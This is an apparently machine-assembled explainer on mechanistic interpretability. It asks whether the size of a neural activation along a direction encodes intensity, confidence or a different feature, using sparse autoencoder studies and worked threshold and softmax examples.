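# When the size of an activation changes its meaning: magnitude and direction in neural representations

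## Directions, lengths and readouts

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which facts about the input these numbers carry and how the network uses them. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers often reason about the arrow's direction and length. They usually assume that a direction represents a concept and that the distance along it represents how strongly the concept is present. Many measurements fit this assumption, but in some trained networks a greater distance along the same direction represents something different.

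### The residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep one activation vector per token that runs through the whole network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. A token enters as an embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both blocks take a linear projection of the stream as their input and add their output back to it. After layer ℓ, the stream for one token is a plain sum:

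h_ℓ = h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_0 is the embedding, and a_k and m_k are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer k. (The formula leaves out the normalization step that rescales the stream before each block takes its input. That step matters a good deal once lengths are in question.)

In the Qwen models that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides tools to analyse, the stream is between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers long. No single number is a natural unit of meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour, even though a given coordinate would then hold something different. A direction can run across all the coordinates, and it keeps its meaning after the rotation because it rotates with everything else.

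### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. The idea that a feature is a direction goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of the modern version to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In that version, every feature i has a direction W_i and, on a given input, a value x_i. The activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … over the features present. If "French" has the value 2 and "open quotation" the value 0.5, the vector is twice the French direction plus half the quotation direction.

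In this picture, only the final step, from feature values to activation vector, is linear. Finding a feature's value, such as whether a text is sarcastic, may take many layers of nonlinear computation. The practical reason to expect linearity in the final step is that a typical layer begins with a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear representation would take several. Elhage, Hume and colleagues add that a neuron that matches its input against a template naturally gives a larger output for a better match. This suggests that size could measure how closely the input matches the template, which is not obviously the same as how much of the property is present.

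In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge the linear picture to be a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

### Norm and coefficient

The literature uses "magnitude" for at least three quantities, and a finding about one can easily be false of another. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) uses it for the length of the whole activation vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses it for the multiplier in front of one particular direction. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use "feature magnitudes" for the outputs of a sparse autoencoder (explained below).

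The length of the whole vector is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖x‖ = √(x_1² + x_2² + … + x_n²)

The coefficient belongs to a vector and a direction together. Take a direction d, scaled so that its own norm is 1. The coefficient of x along d is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

c = d · x = d_1x_1 + d_2x_2 + … + d_nx_n

A two-dimensional example shows how an activation's norm differs from its coefficient along a direction. Let d be the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and let the activation be x = (12, −5). Its norm is √(144 + 25) = 13, and its coefficient along d is 0.6 × 12 − 0.8 × 5 = 3.2. If the activation changes to (6, 8), the norm falls to 10 and the coefficient rises to 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. If d represents a feature, that feature is now about three times as strong, even though the vector is shorter. The norm fell because the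 first vector had a component of length 12.6 perpendicular to d, and the second has none. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared norm always equals the squared coefficient plus the squared length of the perpendicular component.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to d, so a single feature has little effect on the norm. If a vector has norm 100 and coefficient 1 along some direction, tripling that coefficient and leaving the rest unchanged raises the norm to about 100.04.

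In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three language models, the mean norm of the residual stream grows over the five layers examined by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. A coefficient of 5 is therefore a much smaller share of the vector late in the network than early on. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in seven models, norms within a layer cluster tightly, so activations differ from one another mostly in direction. Their coefficients can still vary widely. For example, (8, −6) and (6, 8) both have norm 10, but their coefficients along d = (0.6, 0.8) are 0 and 10.

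The Qwen team had to discard outlier activations with extremely large norms before training its tools, and in two of its models these came mostly from the first token of a sequence. It would be a mistake to interpret such a large norm as the strength of a concept in the text.

### Linear readouts and thresholds

A coefficient matters to the network only if some later computation depends on it. A readout is any computation, in the network or in a researcher's tool, that extracts a property from an activation. The simplest is the linear readout:

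z = w · x + b

The weight vector w sets how much each entry of x counts, and the bias b adds a constant to the result. When w = d and b = 0, the readout is the coefficient along d.

The weight vector doesn't have to point in the feature's own direction, though. For a feature with direction (1, 0), the weights (1, 10) recover its full value even though the two vectors are about 84 degrees apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature and the direction reading it out can be almost perpendicular, but that they must nearly align when both vectors have norms near 1.

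Moving the activation a distance t along d changes a linear readout by t(w · d), at the same rate wherever the move starts. Along any one line, then, the output climbs steadily, falls steadily or stays flat. It cannot be high for middling coefficients and low on both sides. Anything of that kind takes a nonlinear step, which networks get from activation functions. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

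ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

It passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. JumpReLU adds a threshold θ greater than zero:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Above the threshold θ, the output is z rather than z − θ, so it jumps from 0 to just over θ as z crosses the threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate why the jump helps. Suppose a readout gives about 3 when a feature is present and about 0.4 when it is absent, because of noise from other features. ReLU lets the 0.4 through, which is a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.4 removes the false positive but also reduces the true value to 2.6. A JumpReLU with threshold θ = 1 outputs 3 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, because the threshold determines whether the feature counts as present without changing values above it.

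TopK keeps the k largest readouts in a list and sets the others to zero. Whether it keeps a readout therefore depends on the other readouts in the list. For example, it may keep a readout of 2 on one input but set it to zero on another where more features than usual are strong.

### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent far more than n properties. The superposition hypothesis holds that they do so by using directions that overlap. The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy network to embed five features in two dimensions, and it arranged them as a pentagon when each feature was rarely active. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees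 apart, so a feature with the value 1 produces a coefficient of about 0.31 along each neighbour and about −0.81 along the two far directions, although none of those four features is present. A ReLU removes the negative values, but the 0.31 remains as interference. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once. Even then, a small coefficient along a direction can be interference from another feature rather than a weak instance of the feature that direction represents. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, because single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts for other reasons as well.

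### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few overlapping directions out of a very large stock, one would like a tool that finds the stock and splits each activation into its parts. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt. It is a small network that researchers train separately on a model's stored activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

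f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In the encoder, x is the activation vector, with n entries. W_enc is a matrix with M rows, where M is much larger than n. Each row is the weight vector of one linear readout, and b_enc holds the M biases. The function σ is ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, and it leaves almost all of the M entries of the output f(x) at zero and the rest positive.

The decoder turns the list back into an activation. Each column of W_dec is a direction d_i in the model's own space, so W_dec f(x) is the sum f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + … + f_Md_M, in which only the active terms count. The offset b_dec is the same for every input. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers so that the reconstruction x̂ comes close to x while few entries of f(x) are active. (Some ways of enforcing this sparseness distort the sizes of the entries.)

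Lieberum and colleagues call each learned unit a latent, to distinguish it from any features the model itself may have. For Qwen3-8B, n is 4,096 and M is about 65,000, with 50 or 100 latents active at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with about 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. One latent responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

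The activation value f_i of a latent is the remaining quantity that goes by the name of magnitude. It resembles a coefficient along d_i, and people often treat it as one, but the encoder's weights can differ from the decoder's direction, and a bias and a threshold intervene. Consider a ReLU latent with the decoder direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from before, encoder weights (0.5, 0.9) and bias −2:

| Activation vector | Norm | Coefficient along d | Latent's activation value |
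|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −6) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (12, −5) | 13 | 3.2 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 8.2 |

The latent is inactive for both the longest vector and a coefficient of 3.2. Anyone who looked only at the latent would think the first two activations were alike in this respect.

The value of a latent, f_i, also depends on the convention for the length of its decoder column, d_i. Halving f_i and doubling the length of d_i gives the same reconstruction, so f_i is meaningful only relative to that length. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) holds every decoder column at norm 1. Templeton and colleagues let the norms vary and multiply f_i by the column's norm afterwards.

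Input scaling makes a bigger difference. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) rescale every activation vector to norm 1 before passing it to the SAE. Their latents therefore take identical values for (12, −5) and (24, −10), even if the model itself treats the two vectors differently. McDougall and colleagues divide all vectors by one shared constant during training, so the two would still differ in length.

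### More of the same, or something else

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which describes a method for detecting harmful prompts, states the usual assumption that direction defines what a concept is and magnitude along that direction corresponds to its intensity. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), includes the same idea in his account of what "linear" should mean, so that scaling a feature up or down changes its intensity but not its meaning. On this view, a larger value along the Golden Gate Bridge direction represents the bridge more strongly, and changing the value never makes it represent a different landmark, such as Alcatraz.

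A larger coefficient along a direction in activation space can mean more of the same thing, just as turning up a volume knob makes the same song louder. This is intensity coding. A larger coefficient can also mean something different, just as turning the tuning dial of an old radio brings in another station. This is magnitude coding of identity, in which the line divides into bands, intervals of coefficients that each have their own meaning. Lee and colleagues list one trained network of this kind among the counterexamples to the linear picture, a recurrent network that stores the positions of tokens in concentric layers. The geometry allows both kinds of coding, so each direction in each model has to be checked.

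## What a larger activation can mean: more of a property, more certainty, or a different property

A larger activation can mean more certainty that a property is present, rather than more of that property or a different one. A latent for sarcasm might take a low value because a sentence is only mildly sarcastic, or because it could be either sarcastic or sincere. These two cases are easy to confuse because heavy sarcasm is usually easier to recognise.

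### Three readings of a coefficient

On the intensity reading, a larger coefficient means more of the same property, though not necessarily in proportion to the coefficient.

On the evidence reading, the coefficient measures how probable it is that the property is present at all. A common way to turn a score c into a probability is the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−c))

A score of 4 gives a probability of 98%. Halving the score lowers the probability to 88%, but doubling it only raises the probability to 99.97%, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Past a certain point, increasing the score barely changes the probability.

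On the identity reading, halving or doubling the coefficient can move it into another band, where it represents a different property. A small change within the same band doesn't change which property it represents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* measures a related quantity, how much a single neuron's activation distributions differ between concepts.

Take a direction that has a coefficient of 4 on a sarcastic review. The three readings then give different accounts of a text with half or twice that value:

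| Reading | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 | Coefficient 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Slightly sarcastic | Sarcastic | Scathing |
| Evidence | 88% likely to be sarcastic | 98% likely | 99.97% likely |
| Identity | A recipe, for example | A sarcastic review | A legal contract, for example |

We can distinguish intensity from evidence by comparing inputs that rank differently on the two. "The soup was slightly warm" describes little heat but is clearly about temperature. "The curry was extremely hot" describes either a high temperature or a lot of chilli. A coefficient for heat should be higher for the curry if it measures intensity and higher for the soup if it measures evidence. A network could also store a mixture, such as the probability multiplied by the amount, in which case neither interpretation would fit exactly.

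### Four tests

Identity is easier to separate from the other two readings, and four tests help to do so.

A researcher can check whether the change is monotonic by sorting inputs by their coefficient and measuring a property at each level. If the coefficient measures intensity, the amount of the property keeps rising. If it measures evidence, the share of inputs that have the property keeps rising. If different bands of the coefficient represent different properties, each property is common in its own band and rare on both sides, so its curve rises and then falls, except in the highest band, where it only rises. Looking only at the largest activations will therefore miss the other bands.

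How the contents of neighbouring values are related depends on what a larger activation means. Under intensity coding, inputs with coefficients of 4 and 5 differ slightly in degree. If the activation measures evidence for a property, high values should come from clear cases and lower values increasingly from near misses. If different bands of values represent different properties, the content can change abruptly at a boundary, for example from recipes to reviews, and the two properties need not be related.

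Inputs might fall into neat groups along a direction without the network using the grouping, so we need to check whether later layers treat the ranges differently. A linear readout cannot single out a middle range, so the ranges matter only if a later nonlinear step separates them. A single threshold is weak evidence that the ranges represent different properties, because a detector that measures evidence for one property also has to end in a yes-or-no decision somewhere.

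**Does an intervention inside one range change only that range's content?** If the range from 3 to 5 is a band, setting the coefficient to zero whenever it falls there should remove that band's content from the model's behaviour and leave the contents of the other bands intact. If the coefficient encodes intensity, the same edit would remove the moderate cases of a single property. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter test from an earlier method called causal scrubbing. If two values supposedly mean the same thing, swapping one for the other should not affect the model's performance. Moving a coefficient from 3.2 to 4.8 should then change nothing, while moving it from 4.8 to 5.2 should change the content. If the model used the coefficient as a linear measure of intensity, the first move would have four times the effect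 of the second.

### Warm, hot and how many

Intensity is the better description of an activation that tracks temperature, because a single ordered property accounts for every value. The first two tests support this description, since temperature rises steadily along the line and neighbouring values differ only slightly. The third test alone would suggest identity, because a model that has to choose between "warm" and "hot" must at some point treat two ranges of temperature differently.

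Counts and dates are harder to classify. Doubling the coefficient for the year 1000 would not give a more intense year 1000, so in this respect each value has its own identity. But years are also ordered, with 1914 next to 1915. Since a count or date is both an amount and the content being represented, it is useful to ask what the network does with the number.

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, which makes single channels (individual coordinates of the residual stream) easier to interpret. For one task, predicting whether a list should close with one bracket or two, they could trace the computation from beginning to end. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text and writes the result to one channel, whose value grows with the depth of nesting. A head in a later layer compares this value with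 a threshold and becomes active only inside nested lists. The channel's value behaves like an intensity, with neighbouring depths getting neighbouring values, but the later head uses it to separate nested lists from flat ones.

The mechanism also explains some of the model's mistakes. Because the channel holds an average, a very long list dilutes the brackets and lowers the value, so the model closes a nested list with a single bracket. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier code comment raises the value, so the model closes a flat list with two. In both cases, something irrelevant to the list's depth changes the coefficient, and the model acts on the wrong depth. The dilution error also occurs in ordinary, non-sparse transformers of similar ability.

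A linear readout can also recover a number accurately when the model represents it along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. A linear readout after the first layer recovers that number with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But the count is not just a coefficient along one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another, within those six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line.

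Ten latents cover this curve. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Each latent's value rises and then falls as the count grows, so a half-strength value can mean a count on either side of the peak, and only the neighbouring latents show which. The latent therefore fails the monotonic test, even though it has no bands with separate contents. The activation represents the count mostly by its direction within the six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of its projection into that space as the model's confidence in its estimate, which is an evidence reading.

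### When a weak activation is only interference

The main false positive in a search for bands comes from superposition. Suppose a model has one direction for bridges and another for ferries, and that their cosine similarity, the dot product of the two unit vectors, is 0.3. A text about ferries with no bridge in it produces the activation x = 10 d_ferry. Its coefficient along the bridge direction is

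d_bridge · x = 10 × 0.3 = 3

Texts about bridges have a coefficient of around 10 along the bridge direction, and texts about ferries have one of around 3. To a researcher who groups texts by this coefficient, the result looks exactly like two bands on one line.

The mistake is clear from the rest of the activation vector. Without its bridge component of 3, x still has length √(10² − 3²), or about 9.5, so nearly all of the vector lies off the bridge line. An intervention that subtracts 3 d_bridge from x brings the bridge coefficient to zero but leaves the ferry coefficient at 10 − 3 × 0.3 = 9.1, so the model still represents ferries at almost full strength. If a value of 3 along the bridge direction meant ferries, the subtraction would have removed them. Adding 3 d_bridge to an activation that contains neither feature produces a ferry coefficient of only 0.9. The range of bridge values that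 seem to indicate ferries also shifts with the ferry coefficient, because a text with a ferry coefficient of 20 has a bridge value of 6.

A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value. But features are not arranged at random. Templeton and colleagues found that latents in Claude 3 Sonnet with high cosine similarity consistently had related meanings or contexts. The strongest interference is therefore likely to come from related concepts, which makes it easy to mistake for a weak or borderline instance of the feature itself. This interference can make both the first and second tests give the wrong result, and only interventions or checking the other active directions will reveal it.

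### Specificity and sensitivity in Claude 3 Sonnet

Two measurements of SAE latents from 2024 are still a common reference point for what weak activations mean, although the model studied is several generations old. Templeton and colleagues chose four latents with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. For each latent, they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, then rated how well the text matched the interpretation, from 0 (the concept is irrelevant throughout the passage) to 3 (the concept cleanly describes the text on which the latent is active).

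Strong activations all received high scores. Specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the latent is active, fell as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The transit latent was weakly active on text such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the decline. The model might use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that a concept is present, which fits the evidence reading. The latent might also be most active on central examples and less active on related ones, which is closer to the intensity reading if activation varies with how well the input matches a template. Interference, flaws in the SAE and a slightly wrong description of the latent would all produce the same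 decline. We cannot use the ratings to choose between these explanations, because a low score shows only that a text fits the description badly. The weak activations would support the identity reading only if they shared some other content, but the examples seem to fit the same theme less and less closely as activation falls.

Many of the weakest activations may also carry little information. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without substantially increasing reconstruction error.

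Specificity leaves out the texts in which the concept is present but the latent is inactive. Turner, Jermyn and Batson examined these in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 128-token snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of the same four concepts, based on how often the text mentioned the concept and how central it was. They then recorded each latent's largest activation in each snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to give enough data, which left three concepts.

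In most of the snippets that contained the concept, the corresponding latent was inactive on every token. For example, the brain sciences latent was zero throughout a passage that Claude had rated 10 for relevance, about how scar tissue in the nervous system inhibits axon growth. For snippets rated 9 or higher, the chosen latents were among the most responsive 0.1% to 10% in the SAE, but far from the top. Other latents were often active where the chosen ones were not. One tended to be active very close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences latent often was not.

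This is evidence against using the value of one latent to measure how much of a concept a text contains. The model itself may still encode intensity, since the SAE may have split one property among several latents. Relevance is also a property of a whole snippet, whereas a latent has a separate value on every token, so relevance might not match the latent's values even if the latent measured something graded.

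Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the same weakness on a larger scale. They used language models to write new texts with the same semantic properties as texts that activated a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to activate, even though human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity also fell as the SAEs got wider, in all seven SAE types they compared. A value of zero is therefore poor evidence that a property is absent, even in a wide SAE.

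### Do latent values track graded properties?

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares latents with human ratings of degree. The researchers used 751 English nouns that people had rated from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and social content. They prompted two of Google's Gemma 3 models to list properties of each noun and recorded the values of candidate latents at the end of the prompt. For most dimensions, the best-matching latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time.

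These correlations are substantial, but they are weaker evidence for intensity coding than they appear, partly because they belong to the best match among many candidates. A latent also doesn't have to be graded to produce them. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a latent that is on for the upper half of the nouns and off for the lower half would have a correlation of about 0.80 with the ratings. A stronger test would check whether higher activations still go with higher ratings among only the nouns that activate the latent. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that holding such latents at a high value made one of the models list more properties of the matching kind, but testing a single fixed value cannot show whether the degree of activation matters.

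*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained with labels for particular thoughts. A latent value above zero indicated the presence of the corresponding thought with high accuracy, and the value was positively correlated with the intensity of the thought expressed in the text. Intensity coding predicts this correlation, but so does evidence coding, because an intensely expressed thought is easier to detect. Unlike the soup and curry examples, the study's sentences were not designed to separate the two explanations.

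### Replacing values with on and off

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes SAEs as a statistical tool for studying text and similar data, replaces every positive activation with the same fixed value by default. Its reason is that the magnitude of an activation is not yet well understood or easy to interpret. The replacement should lose nothing that matters if magnitude carries no relevant information.

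Whether reducing activations to on/off values hurts performance depends on the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on latents pooled over all the tokens of a text, and the classifiers did worse with on/off values than with the original ones, although an earlier study had reported an improvement. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared methods for finding the latents that correspond to labelled concepts in images. Measured by the causal effect of the chosen latents, a method that used only on/off values beat one that used the full values, on both datasets and for all four types of SAE. But the labels recorded only whether a concept was present, so tracking the degree of a concept could not improve a latent's match to them.

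In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders (a variant that predicts an MLP's output from its input) in which every latent had to be exactly 0 or 1. They were motivated by a pattern that they illustrate with an ordinary transcoder latent. In the top seven tenths of its range, the latent was active inside documentation strings in Python code, while in the lower tenths it was active in a wide mixture of other contexts. Its content therefore changed with magnitude, but it is a poor example of bands because the lower range had no single content of its own.

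To score the latents, a language model wrote an explanation of each one and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. The binary latents generally scored higher, for example 0.88 against 0.78 in one run on SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. But replacing the model's own activations with a binary tool's output did more damage to the model's predictions. The binary versions also developed latents that were active extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these were mostly uninterpretable. On the smaller SmolLM2-135M, the advantage in interpretability disappeared once the scores gave more weight to frequently active latents. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these frequently active latents had taken on information that would normally be in weak activations. If so, the weak values carried information, but the experiment doesn't show whether they represented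 the degree of a property, uncertainty about it, or a different property.

All of these studies alter a tool that researchers attach to a model. Gao and colleagues altered the values in the model's own computations. In the parts of their weight-sparse transformers that carry out a given task, they replaced each value x with one of two constants:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

They chose ℓ and r separately for each node (a single neuron or channel) and then measured how much worse the model did at the task. Often the model could still do it, so the exact sizes had not mattered for those tasks. But two constants were not enough for some nodes. One node in the bracket circuit takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Other nodes grow continuously through the text so that the model pays more attention to recent tokens, and even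 three constants would be too few for those.

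## How thresholds divide one direction into several meanings

The three values of that node in the bracket circuit are useful only if a later computation can tell them apart. The highest or lowest value is easy to pick out, but isolating the middle one takes extra computation, and how much depends on the readout.

### One threshold selects a half-line

Let s be the coefficient along some direction, and hold the rest of the activation fixed. A linear readout then reduces to ws + b, where w is a single number. A JumpReLU unit is active when ws + b > θ, and a ReLU unit follows the same rule with θ = 0. Solving for s gives

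s > (θ − b)/w if w is positive

s < (θ − b)/w if w is negative

Either way, the unit is active on a half-line, which is everything on one side of a single boundary. Changing the weight or the bias can move the boundary or switch the active side, but it cannot add a second boundary.

In the earlier example, a coefficient of 2 stands for a recipe, 4 for a sarcastic review and 8 for a legal contract. A unit that activates above 5 can select contracts alone. A unit that activates above 3 selects both reviews and contracts, while one that activates below 3 selects only recipes. A unit with a single threshold can't select only reviews, because their coefficient lies between the other two.

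Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that, in any number of dimensions, a single ReLU neuron can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hulls of the two sets do not meet. On a line, the convex hull of a set is the interval from its smallest member to its largest. The hull of the recipes and contracts runs from 2 to 8, so it contains the reviews at 4. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that the latents of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have the same restriction.

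### Bands and bumps

A second threshold removes the restriction. Let H(x) be 1 when x is above zero and 0 otherwise. For a < b, the difference

H(z − a) − H(z − b)

is 0 − 0 = 0 when z is at or below a, 1 − 0 = 1 when z is between a and b, and 1 − 1 = 0 when z is above b. This is a step band. JumpReLU units produce a variant of it. Because their output above the threshold is z itself, subtracting a unit with threshold b from one with threshold a gives z inside the band and 0 outside. The output therefore keeps the exact coefficient.

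ReLU has no jump, but three ReLU units can make a triangular bump:

ReLU(z − a) − 2 ReLU(z − m) + ReLU(z − b), with m midway between a and b

Its slope is 0 up to a, then 1 up to m, then 1 − 2 = −1 up to b, and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 from there on. Because m is the midpoint, the fall exactly cancels the rise, and the output stays at zero beyond b. With a = 3, m = 4 and b = 5, all three constructions isolate the reviews:

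| Coefficient z | Step band | JumpReLU difference | Triangular bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (recipe) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 (review) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 (contract) | 0 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 5 − 8 + 3 = 0 |

The additions and subtractions require no extra computation, because the next layer's linear readout already performs them. The third ReLU unit is unnecessary if the next layer has its own threshold. ReLU(z − 3) − 2 ReLU(z − 4) is positive only between 3 and 5 and turns negative after that, so a ReLU in the next layer can remove the negative part.

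Zhang and colleagues consider another way of combining neurons, in which a group detects a concept only when all its members are active. For example, one neuron active above 3 and another active below 5 would together detect the reviews. A finite group like this exists as long as the convex hull of the concept's activations contains no activations from other inputs. If the reviews had activations of 2 and 8 and the recipes had activations of 4, any group that detected all the reviews would also detect the recipes. The network would then need one band around 2, another around 8, and a step that accepts activations in either band.

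### Reading many classes off one line

A language model's output layer computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, and argmax picks the largest. Each logit is linear in s, so none of them can peak in the middle of the line, yet comparing them can still divide the line into as many bands as there are classes. Give class k, for every integer k in some range, the logit

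ks − k²/2

Completing the square turns the logit for class k into s²/2 − (s − k)²/2. The first term is the same for every class, so the class with the largest logit is the integer nearest to s. At s = 3.2, for example, the logits for 2, 3 and 4 are 4.4, 5.1 and 4.8, so the model outputs 3. The logit for class k rises above that of class k − 1 at s = k − ½ and falls below that of class k + 1 at s = k + ½. Each comparison between two classes gives one threshold, and an interior class has the largest logit between two of these thresholds.

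If every integer is a class, softmax with these logits gives the winning class a probability of only 39%. Multiplying all the weights and biases by 10 raises that probability to 95% without moving any boundary between classes.

The bias −k²/2 is essential. Without it, the logits are w_k s, so the class with the largest w_k wins for every positive s, the class with the smallest w_k wins for every negative s, and the classes in between never win. Increasing s from 0.1 to 100 can change the winner's probability but not which class wins. A softmax without biases can therefore use distance along the line as evidence for one class, but not to tell several classes apart.

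Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, prove the same limit for numbers stored at different distances along a ray from the origin. They also show that the bias need not belong to the output layer. If number i has the two-dimensional embedding (a_i, 1) and class j has the output weights (2a_j, −a_j²), the logit is

2a_i a_j − a_j² = a_i² − (a_i − a_j)²

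which is largest when j = i. The embeddings still lie on a straight line, but the line misses the origin, and the constant second coordinate does the work of a bias.

In more dimensions, a class without a bias can never win if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) extended the analysis to output layers with biases. Biases create bounded winning regions, so the scale of the input matters. For example, a class that wins only when s > 149.5 can never win if s never gets that large. They searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that could never win. Only 13 of the translation models had any, and those tokens were mostly rare and noisy. Real output layers have hundreds of input dimensions, which gives nearly every token a direction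 in which it can win.

### What the levels cost

So far the coefficients have been exact. In a real network they vary from input to input, partly because other features interfere. Suppose that each coefficient is its intended level plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that neighbouring levels are a distance Δ apart, and that the readout picks the nearest level. An interior level is misread when the noise exceeds Δ/2 in either direction, which happens with probability

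2[1 − Φ(Δ/2σ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Δ = 4σ this is 2 × (1 − 0.9772), or about 4.6%. The two end levels have a neighbour on only one side, so their error is half as large.

A range of length R has room for N = 1 + R/Δ levels, rounded down. With σ = 0.5 and coefficients from 0 to 20, the range is 40σ long:

| Spacing | Levels that fit | Interior levels misread |
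|---|---|---|
| 2σ = 1 | 21 | 31.7% |
| 4σ = 2 | 11 | 4.6% |
| 6σ = 3 | 7 | 0.27% |

A modest increase in spacing makes errors much rarer. Adding levels requires the range to grow in proportion. For example, 150 levels spaced 4σ apart need a range of 149 × 4σ = 596σ.

The alternative is to give each class its own direction. If 150 classes have mutually perpendicular directions and the same noise affects each one, a coefficient of about 4.5σ on the correct direction keeps the error near 4.6%. Classes must be farther apart than on the line, about 6.3σ, because each now has 149 equally close neighbors instead of two. The activations are more than a hundred times shorter than the longest ones on the line, but they take up 150 dimensions instead of one.

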